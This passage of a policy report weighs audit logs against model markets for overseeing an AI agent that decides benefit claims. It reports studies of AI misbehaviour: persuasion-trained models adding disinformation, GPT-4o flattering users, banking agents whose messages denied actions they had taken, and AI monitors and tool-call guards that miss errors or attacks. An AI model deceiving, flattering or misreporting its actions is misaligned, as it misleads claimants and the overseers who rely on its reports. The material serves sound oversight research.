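m = n / (1 + (n − 1)c).

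Three models with a correlation of 0.77 therefore count as 3 / 2.54, or about 1.2.

| Error correlation | 3 models | 12 models | Any number of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 12 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.8 | At most 5 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | At most 1.3 |

With a correlation of 0.77, the office gains almost nothing by averaging twelve models instead of three. But the formula applies only to averaging. If the office uses spot checks to find the single most accurate model, it can still gain from having twelve to choose from.

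Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, found a lower correlation among newer models trading a simulated share. They gave seven models 64 market situations and looked at the part of each model's trades not explained by the gap between the share's price and its true value. Averaging any number of models could remove only about half of the variance in this part, so by the formula above, they would never count as more than about two independent models. More capable models also behaved more alike, whether or not they came from the same company. The evidence for this trend is weaker than 21 independent pairs would provide, because the 21 pairs in the analysis all came from the same seven models.

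It wasn't always harmful for models to behave alike. In simulated markets where language models traded alongside random traders, prices followed the share's true value more closely as the models' share of the trading grew. Every model then received the same eight comments, all claiming that the estimate of the true value was 25% to 30% too high. When models did all the trading, prices ended up five to seven times as far from the true value as they were with random traders alone.

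Each of these markets used copies of a single model, so the experiment didn't test whether a mixture of models would have resisted the false comments. But even very different models can all refuse the woman if the office sends them the same wrong earnings, so a second, independent source of earnings data would protect her better than a thirteenth model.

### Training models to win an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied what happens to models trained to win people over. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, wrote sales pitches from real product descriptions, campaign statements from politicians' biographies, and social media posts from news articles.

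El and Zou had a model write two versions of a message for each item. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini with different life stories, chose the version they preferred. El and Zou trained the model on the winning versions. In a variant, they also trained it to predict what the simulated people thought. They tested the model on 1,024 new items per task and had GPT-4o check its messages for harmful content. The table gives the percentage of messages with each problem before and after training with the variant.

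| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misleading claims | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the instructions told the models to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another changed the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Disinformation rose by 189% in Qwen's social media posts but fell by 29% in Llama's.

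The relative increases sound more alarming than the absolute ones. The paper's summary reports a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, which reflects an increase in Llama's rate from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches per thousand. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and in two rounds it flagged the same share before and after training. The rise in Qwen's disinformation is much too large to attribute to variation between rounds.

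El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by age, sex, income and similar details. Misleading sales claims and populist rhetoric rose again for both models and both training methods, but 7 of the 20 measurements fell. So the effect depends partly on the audience. Some of the harm might also come from the training itself and not from what the audience preferred, so it would help to test models trained on randomly chosen messages.

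In the one test with real people, participants preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. Learning to please simulated customers evidently helped the model please real ones too. Nobody has shown that larger models respond to this training the same way.

### What the judges can see

The simulated customers saw two sales pitches but not the product, so they couldn't tell that the silicone was made up. In the drug example, the doctor knows how well each model serves her patients before she picks one. Competition improves the models if the people choosing between them can find out which answers are right; otherwise it rewards whatever sounds right.

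The benefits office could create competition that corrects errors or competition that adds them, depending on what jurors check. If jurors see only each model's decision and its letter of explanation, a model can win by writing a confident letter, even if it used the wrong person's earnings. Jurors who open the file and compare the tax record with the payslips would catch that error and rule against the model.

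Not every check has to be this thorough. Suppose two equally good models compete and each wins half the time. One of them starts inventing supporting details, which raises its wins to 56% among jurors who read only the letters. It always loses among jurors who open the file, because they reject the invented details. If jurors open the file in a share q of the checks, the model wins 0.56 × (1 − q) of the time, which is less than half once q is above about 11%. As with the selection of claims, the developers must not know in advance which checks will be thorough.

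An AI judge can be a poor substitute for a juror who reads the file. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrate models that are less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. The judges often inflated the scores of models from their own company even more. A market that used such a judge would reward developers for copying the judge's errors.

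### Leaderboards and lost customers

AI developers already compete for audiences. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, visitors vote for whichever of two anonymous answers they prefer. In April 2025, Meta took second place with an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that it had tuned for conversation. A company that chose Maverick because of that ranking could have got only the public version, which came about thirtieth.

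Keeping the answers secret would have stopped the GG24 entrants who copied the jury, but it doesn't help when voters prefer a charming answer to a correct one.

Customers can push a developer to correct a model when they notice what is wrong with it. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users complained that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It later explained that it had added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Users' ratings had therefore probably helped to cause the behaviour that users complained about.

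Flattery is easy to notice, but a wrongly refused claim looks like any other refusal. Even a customer who discovers the fault gains little by switching if the rival models make the same mistake. In the benefits case, the customer is the office, which has little reason to replace the model because a wrong refusal saves the office money, even though it costs the woman her rent.

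## How reliable jurors and human reviewers are

People judge AI decisions in three roles. Jurors set the reference answers for a sample of cases, reviewers approve or overturn individual decisions, and courts or appeal bodies settle disputes, for example between the benefits office and a claimant. The consequences of a mistake depend on the role. If a juror wrongly refuses one of the 1,000 sampled claims, models that make the same mistake gain influence over the other 999,000. A reviewer's mistake affects one person and an appeal can still correct it, but a mistake by the appeal body may be final.

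### How often the Deep Funding jurors agreed

Between December 2024 and March 2025, 51 jurors in the Deep Funding pilot made 611 comparisons. Of these, 402 were among 35 major Ethereum projects of similar standing. The other 209 were among 144 pieces of general software those projects use, from critical components to minor utilities.

When two jurors compared the same pair of projects, they picked the same one 63% of the time for the major projects and 89% for the more varied software. Choosing at random, they would agree 50% of the time. The percentages come from only 60 and 28 pairs, respectively, so the first could easily be off by 12 points.

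Two jurors can agree and both be wrong, but their rate of agreement gives a rough idea of their accuracy. Suppose every comparison has a right answer and each juror finds it with probability p, independently of the others. Two jurors agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)².

Agreement of 63% then implies that each juror is right about 76% of the time, and 89% implies about 94%. The majority vote of three jurors who are each right 76% of the time is right about 85% of the time, and with five such jurors it is right about 90% of the time. Jurors who share a prejudice agree more often than the formula assumes, so it overstates their accuracy.

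Deep Funding's designers disagreed about whether jurors should spend seconds or minutes on each comparison. The median time between votes, which includes typing and interruptions, was 2.8 minutes for the major projects and 1.3 minutes for the other software. Taking longer made no clear difference to the answers on major projects. On the other software, the slower of two jurors usually saw a smaller gap between the projects but rarely picked a different winner.

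This is weak evidence that jurors can safely hurry. Jurors chose how long to take, and people probably spend more time on comparisons they find difficult. There was also no right answer to score them against. A juror deciding a benefit claim needs time to check the tax record, which can change her answer.

### Exaggeration or disagreement

In *Lessons from Building Verdict*, Niemerg gives different totals for the pilot, with about 650 comparisons by 45 jurors over roughly nine months. The longer period may explain the extra comparisons. The figure of 51 jurors is the sum of 30 people who compared major projects and 21 who compared other software, so it may double-count people who did both.

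Niemerg found that jurors disagreed 40% of the time about which project deserved more. Their median estimate of how many times more it deserved was 5, but the shares that best fitted all the comparisons had a median ratio of only 1.8. He concludes that jurors exaggerated differences by a factor of about three.

Disagreement could account for much of this gap, even if no juror exaggerated. By the formula above, 40% disagreement means that about 72% of jurors favour one project and 28% favour the other. If every juror answers "5 times" for the project they favour, the opposing answers largely cancel out. Averaging the logarithms, as the contest's scoring rule does, gives (0.72 − 0.28) × ln 5 ≈ 0.71, which corresponds to a ratio of about 2.

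The organisers need to know which explanation is right, because the remedies differ. They could correct a consistent exaggeration by scaling down every answer, but they would need more jurors or a clearer question to deal with disagreement. Gasquez suggests asking only which project deserves more, without the multiplier.

That would also limit the damage from extreme answers. One juror in the pilot rated Solidity, a programming language, 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing programs in it. After the organisers combined this rating with the other comparisons, Solidity received roughly 25% of the funding. The original app didn't show jurors how their answers would affect the shares, so nobody knows whether this juror intended that result.

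### Showing jurors the AI's answer

Niemerg's jury app, Verdict, recommends answers and gives jurors an AI-written summary of each project. Jurors liked the summaries most, because few people know all 98 projects. The AI also pre-filled estimates for dependencies, so a project's maintainers (the people who look after its code) typically had to correct four to seven entries instead of comparing as many as 70 from scratch. Some corrections used information the AI didn't have. For example, one maintainer argued for a larger share for a component because of its role in work still being planned.

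But this help may have made the jury less independent of the models it judges. Niemerg instructed the language model that writes the recommendations to depart from Gasquez's weights less than 10% of the time. He also gave the model each project's rank so that its summary would be worded to suit the project's importance. A juror who ignored the recommendation and read only the summary could still pick up a hint of the ranking.

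Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how a language model's suggestions affected 410 people who labelled texts in tasks with more than one reasonable answer. Those who saw the suggestions adopted them so often that the overall mix of labels changed. They felt more confident but worked no faster. When the researchers scored language models against these labels, the models appeared significantly better than before. In a model market, those higher scores would earn a developer prize money.

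Deep Funding could measure how much the AI recommendations sway its jurors by hiding the recommendations from a random half of the jurors. It could also have jurors answer first, then show them the recommendation and let them revise. If the organisers scored models only against the first answers, jurors could still use the AI to catch mistakes without raising the AI's score. The summaries would be less likely to bias jurors if the model that wrote them was not given the ranking.

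Easier work did not attract many jurors. Buterin and the Ethereum Foundation both shared the public launch in December 2025, but after about three months the site had only about 50 logins, and roughly 20 people had completed the whole process. Most of the data came from personal requests, and the best came from sessions where the programme's leader sat down with a maintainer.

Niemerg recommends requiring each of the 98 projects to supply a juror before it can receive money. These jurors would know their own projects well, but they would gain by overrating them, especially when asked how much of the credit their project should keep. The organisers could have them judge only other people's projects, but would then lose much of the knowledge they wanted.

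### Specialists who missed planted errors

Deep Funding cannot measure its jurors' accuracy because nobody knows the right shares. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by planting claims whose truth they knew. They recruited PhD-level specialists who had each published research in the field they checked. The specialists chose questions, AI models wrote reports on them, and the specialists checked selected sentences. The specialists knew about the hidden tests and knew that their full pay depended on passing them, but they judged only 60.8% of the planted claims correctly.

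The test set contained 143 planted claims, 120 of which the researchers had altered to make them false, so the score mostly measures how well people spot errors. The specialists misjudged 56 claims. At most 23 of those were true, so the specialists accepted between 33 and 56 of the 120 false claims (28% to 47%). Someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. Only 27% of the claims in the rest of the test set were unsupported, so the specialists' accuracy on ordinary claims could be quite different.

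The researchers then showed the specialists an AI checker's verdicts and reasons. The specialists were to accept a change only if the AI's evidence was stronger than the evidence already recorded.

| First answers | Number of claims | Specialist right after seeing the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 64 |
| Specialist wrong, AI right | 40 | 32 |
| Specialist right, AI wrong | 23 | 19 |
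| Both wrong | 16 | 0 |

The AI alone was right on 73% of the claims, and the specialists with its help were right on 80%. Two more rounds with stronger AI checkers raised the specialists' accuracy to 90.9%. No comparison group rechecked the claims without an AI, so some of the improvement may have come from looking at them again.

The specialists gave in to wrong advice on only 4 of 23 claims. They may have resisted it because they had already committed to an answer and had two sets of evidence to compare. The last row of the table is more worrying for the benefits office. If the reviewer and the AI both overlook the name on the tax record, showing either one the other's answer won't help.

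### Reviewers who defer to AI advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), its strength seems to depend on the task, the design of the screen and how accountable people are for their decisions.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On mammograms with wrong suggestions, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced. The researchers had made up the suggestions, so the study doesn't show how often a working system would mislead anyone. But people may trust an agent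 that has been right for months even more than the radiologists trusted this system after ten correct suggestions.

Other experiments found weaker effects. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no knowledge of the task or stake in it, whereas all four that found no bias used experts doing tasks similar to their usual work. This should reassure an office with experienced caseworkers, although the radiologists were also experts.

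Good AI advice also helps people. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice made a correct decision far more likely, while wrong advice lowered accuracy below the unaided level. It adds that showing the AI's reasons doesn't consistently protect people from its mistakes and can increase their trust in wrong advice. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), about food assistance in the United States, mentions a randomised trial in which chatbots, when accurate, helped caseworkers answer factual questions.

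Some deference is reasonable. Suppose the office's agent is right on 97% of claims and a caseworker working alone is right on 82%. She will be right more often if she accepts all of the agent's decisions. But then she corrects none of its errors, and the office gains nothing from having her review claims.

To be useful, the reviewer has to know when to disagree with the agent. Suppose the agent makes 30 mistakes in 1,000 claims. If she catches 46% of them, she corrects about 14, but she improves the overall result only if she wrongly overturns fewer than 14 of the 970 correct decisions. Telling her to be more sceptical could make the result worse. She needs evidence that helps her tell the mistakes from the correct decisions, such as a payslip that contradicts the tax record.

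People can also stop following advice over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites research on Kentucky judges who adjusted their decisions to a risk-assessment tool and then drifted back towards their old habits. An office therefore can't assume that the effect it measures in a reviewer's first month will last.

### Community Notes: machines write and people rate

On X, volunteers propose notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate them. An algorithm shows a note publicly if people who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting language models write notes while only people rate them, and X admitted the first AI note writer that September.

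The result resembles a model market because anyone can enter an AI writer, and people's ratings determine how many notes it may publish. Its score is its notes rated helpful minus those rated unhelpful, divided by all its recent notes with enough ratings to count. A score of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500.

Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that in June 2026 one AI writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those shown publicly, while using only 22% of the ratings. It saves volunteers' time by predicting which notes they will like, and it can withdraw a note after as few as three ratings if the note looks likely to fail. The researchers work for SpaceXAI, which built this writer, but the writer must use the same public interface and is subject to the same limits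 as its competitors.

Developers train the AI writer on past ratings, so it learns what people find helpful, which may differ from what is true. Notes that people found helpful were usually accurate, at least before AI writers joined. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate. Specialists could test whether this still holds by checking a random sample of the AI's notes against the sources.

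The ratings also depend on more than the quality of a note. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 written by people on the same posts. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all rated the AI's notes higher on average, but X showed 13% of the AI's notes and 18% of the human ones.

Timing explains at least part of this. X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes tended to arrive later and received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes. The algorithm marks down notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human ones. A benefits office can avoid this problem by scoring all its models on the same claims.

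### Judges with money on the verdict

Community Notes raters seldom gain anything from a particular note, but on Polymarket, a prediction market, some of the people who settle disputes have bet on the result.

Polymarket leaves disputed bets to UMA, a separate service. Somebody proposes an outcome and puts down a deposit. If nobody objects within a set period of between two hours and two days, the outcome stands. If somebody does object, people who hold UMA's digital token vote on the outcome. Those with more tokens get more votes, and those who vote for the losing side pay a penalty. According to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), people dispute about 1.5% of proposals, and a vote takes 48 to 96 hours.

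In one of the best-known disputes, traders bet over $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit between 22 May and 30 June 2025. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called it a suit, while others pointed out that the pieces didn't match and that he had no tie. The token holders ruled that it was not a suit, and the losers complained that a small group controlled the vote. UMA's co-founder denied any manipulation (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026, *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*).

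A Wall Street Journal analysis in Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes* found that in nearly one in five disputes over a year, more than 300 in total, at least one voter had a financial stake in the bet. In most disputes, the ten largest accounts held more than half the votes. The foundation that oversees UMA replied that it had seen no credible evidence of manipulation and that the complaints came from a few traders who had lost money.

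Even honest voters can have an incentive to vote against their own judgement. UMA penalises voters who disagree with the majority, intending to push them towards the correct outcome. But a voter who thinks the jacket is a suit and expects the others to say it isn't does best by voting with them. Paying reviewers for agreeing with their peers has this weakness, which makes a large majority less convincing. In another dispute, 87% of the votes supported the view that Israel's ceasefire with the Lebanese government also covered Hezbollah, the militant group. That may have been the right reading of the rules, but voters guessing how the others would vote could have produced the same majority.

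A UMA voter known as Scout admitted betting on disputes he helped settle, and defended this by saying that people with no money at stake spent "five minutes max" on research. He may be right that they are careless, but that is a reason to pay disinterested jurors for careful work and check it. Courts pay judges and bar them from cases they have a stake in. UMA would struggle to enforce such a ban because most of its voters are anonymous.

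Vigna's *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (2026) reports on a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's process for deciding what is true can be manipulated. In October 2026 Polymarket began testing a replacement system that can settle bets through UMA or other sources, according to The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026).

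Wen and colleagues asked five language models, which had no bets of their own, to judge 259 disputed bets using only information from before the vote. The best model agreed with the token holders 90% of the time. But a model that repeated a wrong ruling by the token holders was scored as correct. The researchers also don't report how well a simple rule, such as always answering "no", would have done.

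### What appeals reveal

The share of appeals that succeed is a poor guide to how many decisions were wrong, as with other checks that people trigger themselves. According to KFF, a health policy research organisation, the private insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans, mainly for older Americans, refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval of treatment in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed about 82% of the appealed refusals at least in part.

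Appeals therefore overturned just under 10% of all refusals. If the unappealed refusals were all correct, the error rate was about 10%. If they were wrong as often as the appealed ones, it was about 82%. Only a random sample could narrow this down. Some reversals may also have come from new documents, in which case the first decision could have been reasonable on the evidence available. The figures don't separate decisions by software from decisions by people.

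A lawsuit filed in 2023 alleges that UnitedHealth cut off patients' care using nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, and that over 90% of the appealed refusals were reversed. If those numbers are right, appeals reversed fewer than 2 in every 1,000 refusals.

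### The right to human review in EU law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. This right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can at least demand human intervention, give her view and contest the decision. A benefits office would normally rely on the third, so the woman's rights would depend on the national law that authorised the system.

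An office might try to avoid Article 22 by having a caseworker approve every refusal, so that no decision is "solely" automated. European data protection authorities advise that this works only if the caseworker's involvement is meaningful and she has the authority and competence to change the decision. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By similar reasoning, Article 22 may still apply to an office whose caseworker accepts nearly every recommendation.

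The AI Act addresses this problem through system design. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override their output, and stop them. This requirement is delayed along with the logging duties. Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The delay does not cover Article 86 itself, but it does cover the definition of a high-risk system on which Article 86 depends, so it is unclear whether a claimant can use this right yet.

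### What the reviewer needs to see

None of these rights will help the woman if the reviewer sees only the agent's decision and its letter. The letter would say that her earnings were too high, and the reviewer would have no reason to doubt it. To find the mistake, she needs:

- the search the agent sent to the tax database and the full result, including the national insurance number and address on the record as well as the earnings
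- the woman's form, payslips and rent agreement
- the benefit rule that applied and the calculation that led to the refusal
- the woman's own account of what is wrong
- any earlier approval, with what the caseworker saw at the time

Most of this would be in the Flight Recorder's eight fields or the documents they point to, but the woman's objection would have to come from the appeal. If the office hadn't kept the original search result, a new search might return the right earnings, and the reviewer would never learn why the first search went wrong.

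The order in which she sees the material also matters, so she could decide the claim from the evidence and record her answer before opening the agent's decision. If the two differ, she would have to say which piece of evidence settled the matter. This takes longer than approving a recommendation, so the office would need to allow time for it. The office could also mix in a few old claims with known mistakes, as Huang and colleagues did, to find out how many its reviewers miss.

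The reviewer must also be allowed to see the tax record of the stranger who shares the woman's name, even if the office withholds it from her. The reviewer can then confirm that the national insurance numbers differ and grant the claim without telling the woman what the stranger earns.

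## What each design costs and how soon it finds an error

The largest cost of an audit log is paying reviewers for the time they spend reading it, while computers and storage cost very little. A model market costs less in reviewers' time but more in computing, because it runs a dozen models to do the work of one.

The budgets below cover a year and a million claims. They exclude the cost of one model to decide the claims, since the office needs that under either design.

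### A year of logs

Suppose the agent's work on each claim produces 20 log entries. *From Anomalies to Failures* (2026) reports a median of 14 events for customer-service conversations and 35 for software tasks in the logs it examined, so 20 is a reasonable guess for a benefit claim. The office would record 20 million entries a year. At the 512 bytes per entry that Bindschaedler and colleagues measured, these would take up about 10 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Anchoring them in batches of 100 would cost about $460 on the cheaper network, or $1.4 million on Ethereum itself.

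Payslips, rent agreements and tool results need more space. At 5 megabytes per claim and an assumed 30 cents per gigabyte per year, storing them would cost $1,500.

This estimate assumes that four engineers, each paid $150,000 a year, connect the recorder to the agent, the tax database and the payment system. A privacy specialist on the same salary decides who may read which records and handles requests to erase data. These guesses may be low. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) signed a £15 million contract to overhaul the software behind its reviews of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes, according to Government Transformation's *DWP strikes £15m deal to overhaul digital service*. That programme is about the size of the office in the example, with 923,630 reviews in 2024–25, according to DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025).

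The programme also shows the actual cost of reviewing a claim. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that an outside company reviewed nearly 155,000 claims for about £42 million, or roughly £270 each. Across the whole programme, each reviewer finished an average of 1.07 claims a day. At an assumed $1.30 to the pound, that comes to $350 per claim and about $50 per hour.

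A British review takes most of a day because the reviewer also asks the claimant for evidence and interviews her by phone. A reviewer who only compared the log with the documents on file could work much faster. Even at ten minutes a claim, though, reviewing a million claims would take about 167,000 hours, or a year's work for 100 people, and would cost $8.3 million. Full reviews of every claim would cost about $350 million.

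The office will therefore read only some of its logs. Suppose 10,000 claimants appeal, a reviewer spends an hour on each case, and an outside firm does full reviews of 1,000 random claims at the British price.

### A year of the market

In the market, three jurors decide each of 1,000 claims. If each juror spent an hour on a claim, the work would take 3,000 hours and cost $150,000. At 2.8 minutes, the median in the Deep Funding pilot, it would take 140 hours and cost $7,000, but those jurors were comparing pairs of software projects, and a benefit claim takes longer to check. The budget includes another $100,000 for someone to recruit and organise the jurors, since Deep Funding got most of its jury data through personal requests.

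Running a model might cost 10 cents per claim. Eleven extra models would then cost $1.1 million. The developers pay this at first, but they will enter only if they expect to recover it from the prizes. With a prize pool of $100,000, the average entrant would spend $100,000 on computing and win about $8,300. The office therefore has to offer prizes large enough to cover the losing entrants' computing as well, plus a reward.

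Outsiders also need the case data, which contains people's earnings and addresses. If the office removes names and national insurance numbers, it removes the evidence that the earnings in the March case belonged to someone else, so no competitor could spot the mistake. If the office instead runs the models on its own computers, developers who sell access to a secret model may refuse to hand it over. The budget covers a second privacy specialist and four engineers to build the scoring system and a secure place to run the models.

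| Yearly cost | Audit log | Model market |
|---|---|---|
| Storage, and anchoring for the log | $2,000 | $1,500 |
| Engineers | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Privacy work | $150,000 | $300,000 |
| Outside review of 1,000 random claims | $350,000 | None |
| Jurors' time | None | $150,000 |
| Recruiting and organising jurors | None | $100,000 |
| Computing for eleven extra models | None | $1,100,000 |
| Prizes beyond the cost of computing | None | $100,000 |
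| Reviewing 10,000 appeals | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Total | $1.6 million | $2.85 million |

More than half of the log budget pays for reading, although people open only about 1% of the logs. If staff also spent ten minutes reading each claim, the total would rise to nearly $10 million.

The market's total cost depends mainly on the price of running a model. At 1 cent per claim it would be about $1.9 million, and at $1 nearly $13 million. The office could avoid most of the computing cost by having each entrant decide a random 20,000 claims, including the 1,000 that go to jurors, and then using only the winner for the rest. The extra computing would then cost $22,000, bringing the total to about $1.8 million, close to the cost of the log. But a single model would decide nearly every claim, and one line of hidden text could fool it each time.

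Neither total includes money that the checks recover. According to the National Audit Office, the British reviews cost about £358 million over three years and saved an estimated £581 million, mostly by finding and preventing overpayments. They cover only people who already receive the benefit, so they would never have reached a woman whose claim the office had refused. Correcting a wrong refusal costs the office money, so a manager who wants reviews to pay for themselves will send reviewers to claims the agent granted.

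### Letting AI read the logs

AI models can read logs much more cheaply than people can. *CodeTracer* (2026) had models search coding agents' logs for the steps that led to failure, which took an average of 31,000 to 57,000 tokens per log. At an assumed $2 per million tokens, reading a million such logs would cost roughly $60,000 to $115,000. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) roughly estimates that three people need about 35 hours of work in total to rate 100 five-minute recorded conversations with voice agents, while two AI models can do it for a few dollars.

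For long tasks, however, the checking can cost more than the work. *UserSWE* (2026) tested coding agents in extended conversations and had AI systems judge the results. Running the cheap DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash as the agent cost an average of 4.3 yuan (about 60 cents) per task, while the judging typically cost about 100 yuan.

A more serious problem is that AI readers miss many errors. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. An AI judge scored each test conversation, and an automatic gate then passed or failed it. A person who read 100 of the conversations found 23 separate defects, but the gate had passed all 100. In a smaller batch, the gate caught 2 of 9 recurring problems.

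The judge had often noted the trouble, reporting a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but its scoring form had headings only for intent, brand voice and personalisation. The judge filed 113 of its 114 notes about order confirmations and shopping carts under brand voice. The gate did not use these scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no answer or broke a fixed rule. An office could avoid both faults by giving the judge suitable headings and sending its notes to a person.

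The tests also contained unusually many of the conversations that the gate handles worst, so the gate would probably miss a smaller share of defects with real customers. People miss defects too. Two people who separately read 80 conversations disagreed on eight, and in seven of those, one of them had overlooked a real defect.

The results in *CodeTracer* were better but still far from reliable. The most thorough model found 55% of the relevant steps, and about 60% of the steps it named were wrong. The models were from 2025, and both models and methods have improved since. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) tested Sauron, a program that lets a model look up specific parts of a log. On real agent failures, Sauron with the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra beat two other methods that used GPT-5.6 Sol, at about half their cost. In a separate test, giving the model the whole log tripled the cost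 and barely improved accuracy.

An AI reader must also see the agent's actions, not just its messages to the customer. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested banking agents and found 287 cases in which they broke the bank's rules. In 26% of them, two AI judges agreed that the agent's message denied the action it had taken. In several, the message refused a withdrawal the agent had already made, so anyone who read only the message would have marked the agent as correct.

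OpenAI already uses this kind of review on its coding agents. In five months, its AI monitor checked tens of millions of sessions within 30 minutes of their end and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. Many of the alerts came from deliberate tests. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, but nobody knows how many cases both the monitor and employees missed.

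The benefits office could afford to check every claim if an AI read them first. The hypothetical checker described earlier would pass about 21,000 claims to people for review. At ten minutes per claim, their review would take 3,500 hours and cost about $175,000. Including the cost of the AI, the total would be under $300,000, compared with $8.3 million for people to read every claim.

A checker that caught only 22% of 1,000 wrong decisions would find 220 of them, whereas 1,000 random checks would find one on average. But the office can't assume that its checker does even this well. Zhang and colleagues point out that if a checker flags nothing, no statistical correction can recover the true error rate from its results. People would have to read a random sample of the claims it passed.

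### Checking a tool call before it runs

Reading a log finds an error after the agent has acted. Aegis, the tool that Yuan, Su and Zhao present in *AEGIS* (2026), checks each tool call beforehand in three steps:

1. It extracts all the text in the call, including text hidden many layers deep.
2. It compares the text with 22 patterns typical of known attacks, such as an added command that deletes a database table.
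3. It checks the call against the operator's own rules.

Aegis then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. The agent pauses for up to five minutes while it waits.

Each check typically takes 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of 1,000 test calls took no more than 23.1 milliseconds. If the office's agent makes three calls per claim, the checks add about 25 milliseconds. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports a median of 53 milliseconds for a similar system.

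Aegis also raised false alarms on 6 of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. At that rate, the office would get 36,000 false alarms a year, or about 144 every working day. The real number could be much higher or lower, because all six came from ordinary database queries that joined conditions with "or". An agent that sends the same few queries all day might match this pattern constantly or never. If a tool kept causing false alarms, the office could exempt it from the pattern.

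The delay is much longer when a person has to review a case. The UK Department for Work and Pensions uses a machine-learning model to flag suspicious requests for advance payments, and caseworkers then review them. The National Audit Office reports that this review delays requests by a median of one day compared with automatic approval. The model also flagged older claimants and people from abroad more often than the fraud found among them justified, so honest people in those groups faced more of the delay and paperwork.

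Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in its test, but these used known techniques, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss new ones. It also can't stop a call that bypasses it. The March case involved no attack. The agent had permission to search the tax database, and a search for a common name doesn't look dangerous.

The office could add a rule that blocks a refusal if the national insurance number on the tax record differs from the claimant's. That rule would have stopped the woman's claim from being refused, but somebody would have had to think of it before March. Other mistakes, such as misreading an unclear clause in a rent agreement, are hard to write a rule for.

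### How long random checks take

Random checks can find mistakes that nobody thought to write a rule for, but they take time. If a share r of claims is wrong and the office makes c random checks a year, spread evenly, the average wait for the first error is

1 / (r × c) years.

If 0.1% of claims are wrong and the office checks 1,000 claims a year, it takes one year on average to find its first error. Half the time it finds one within about eight months, but 5% of the time it takes more than three years. With 10,000 checks a year, the average falls to about five weeks.

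| Share of claims wrong | Average wait with 1,000 checks a year | Average wait with 10,000 checks a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 days | Less than half a day |
| 1% | 5 weeks | 4 days |
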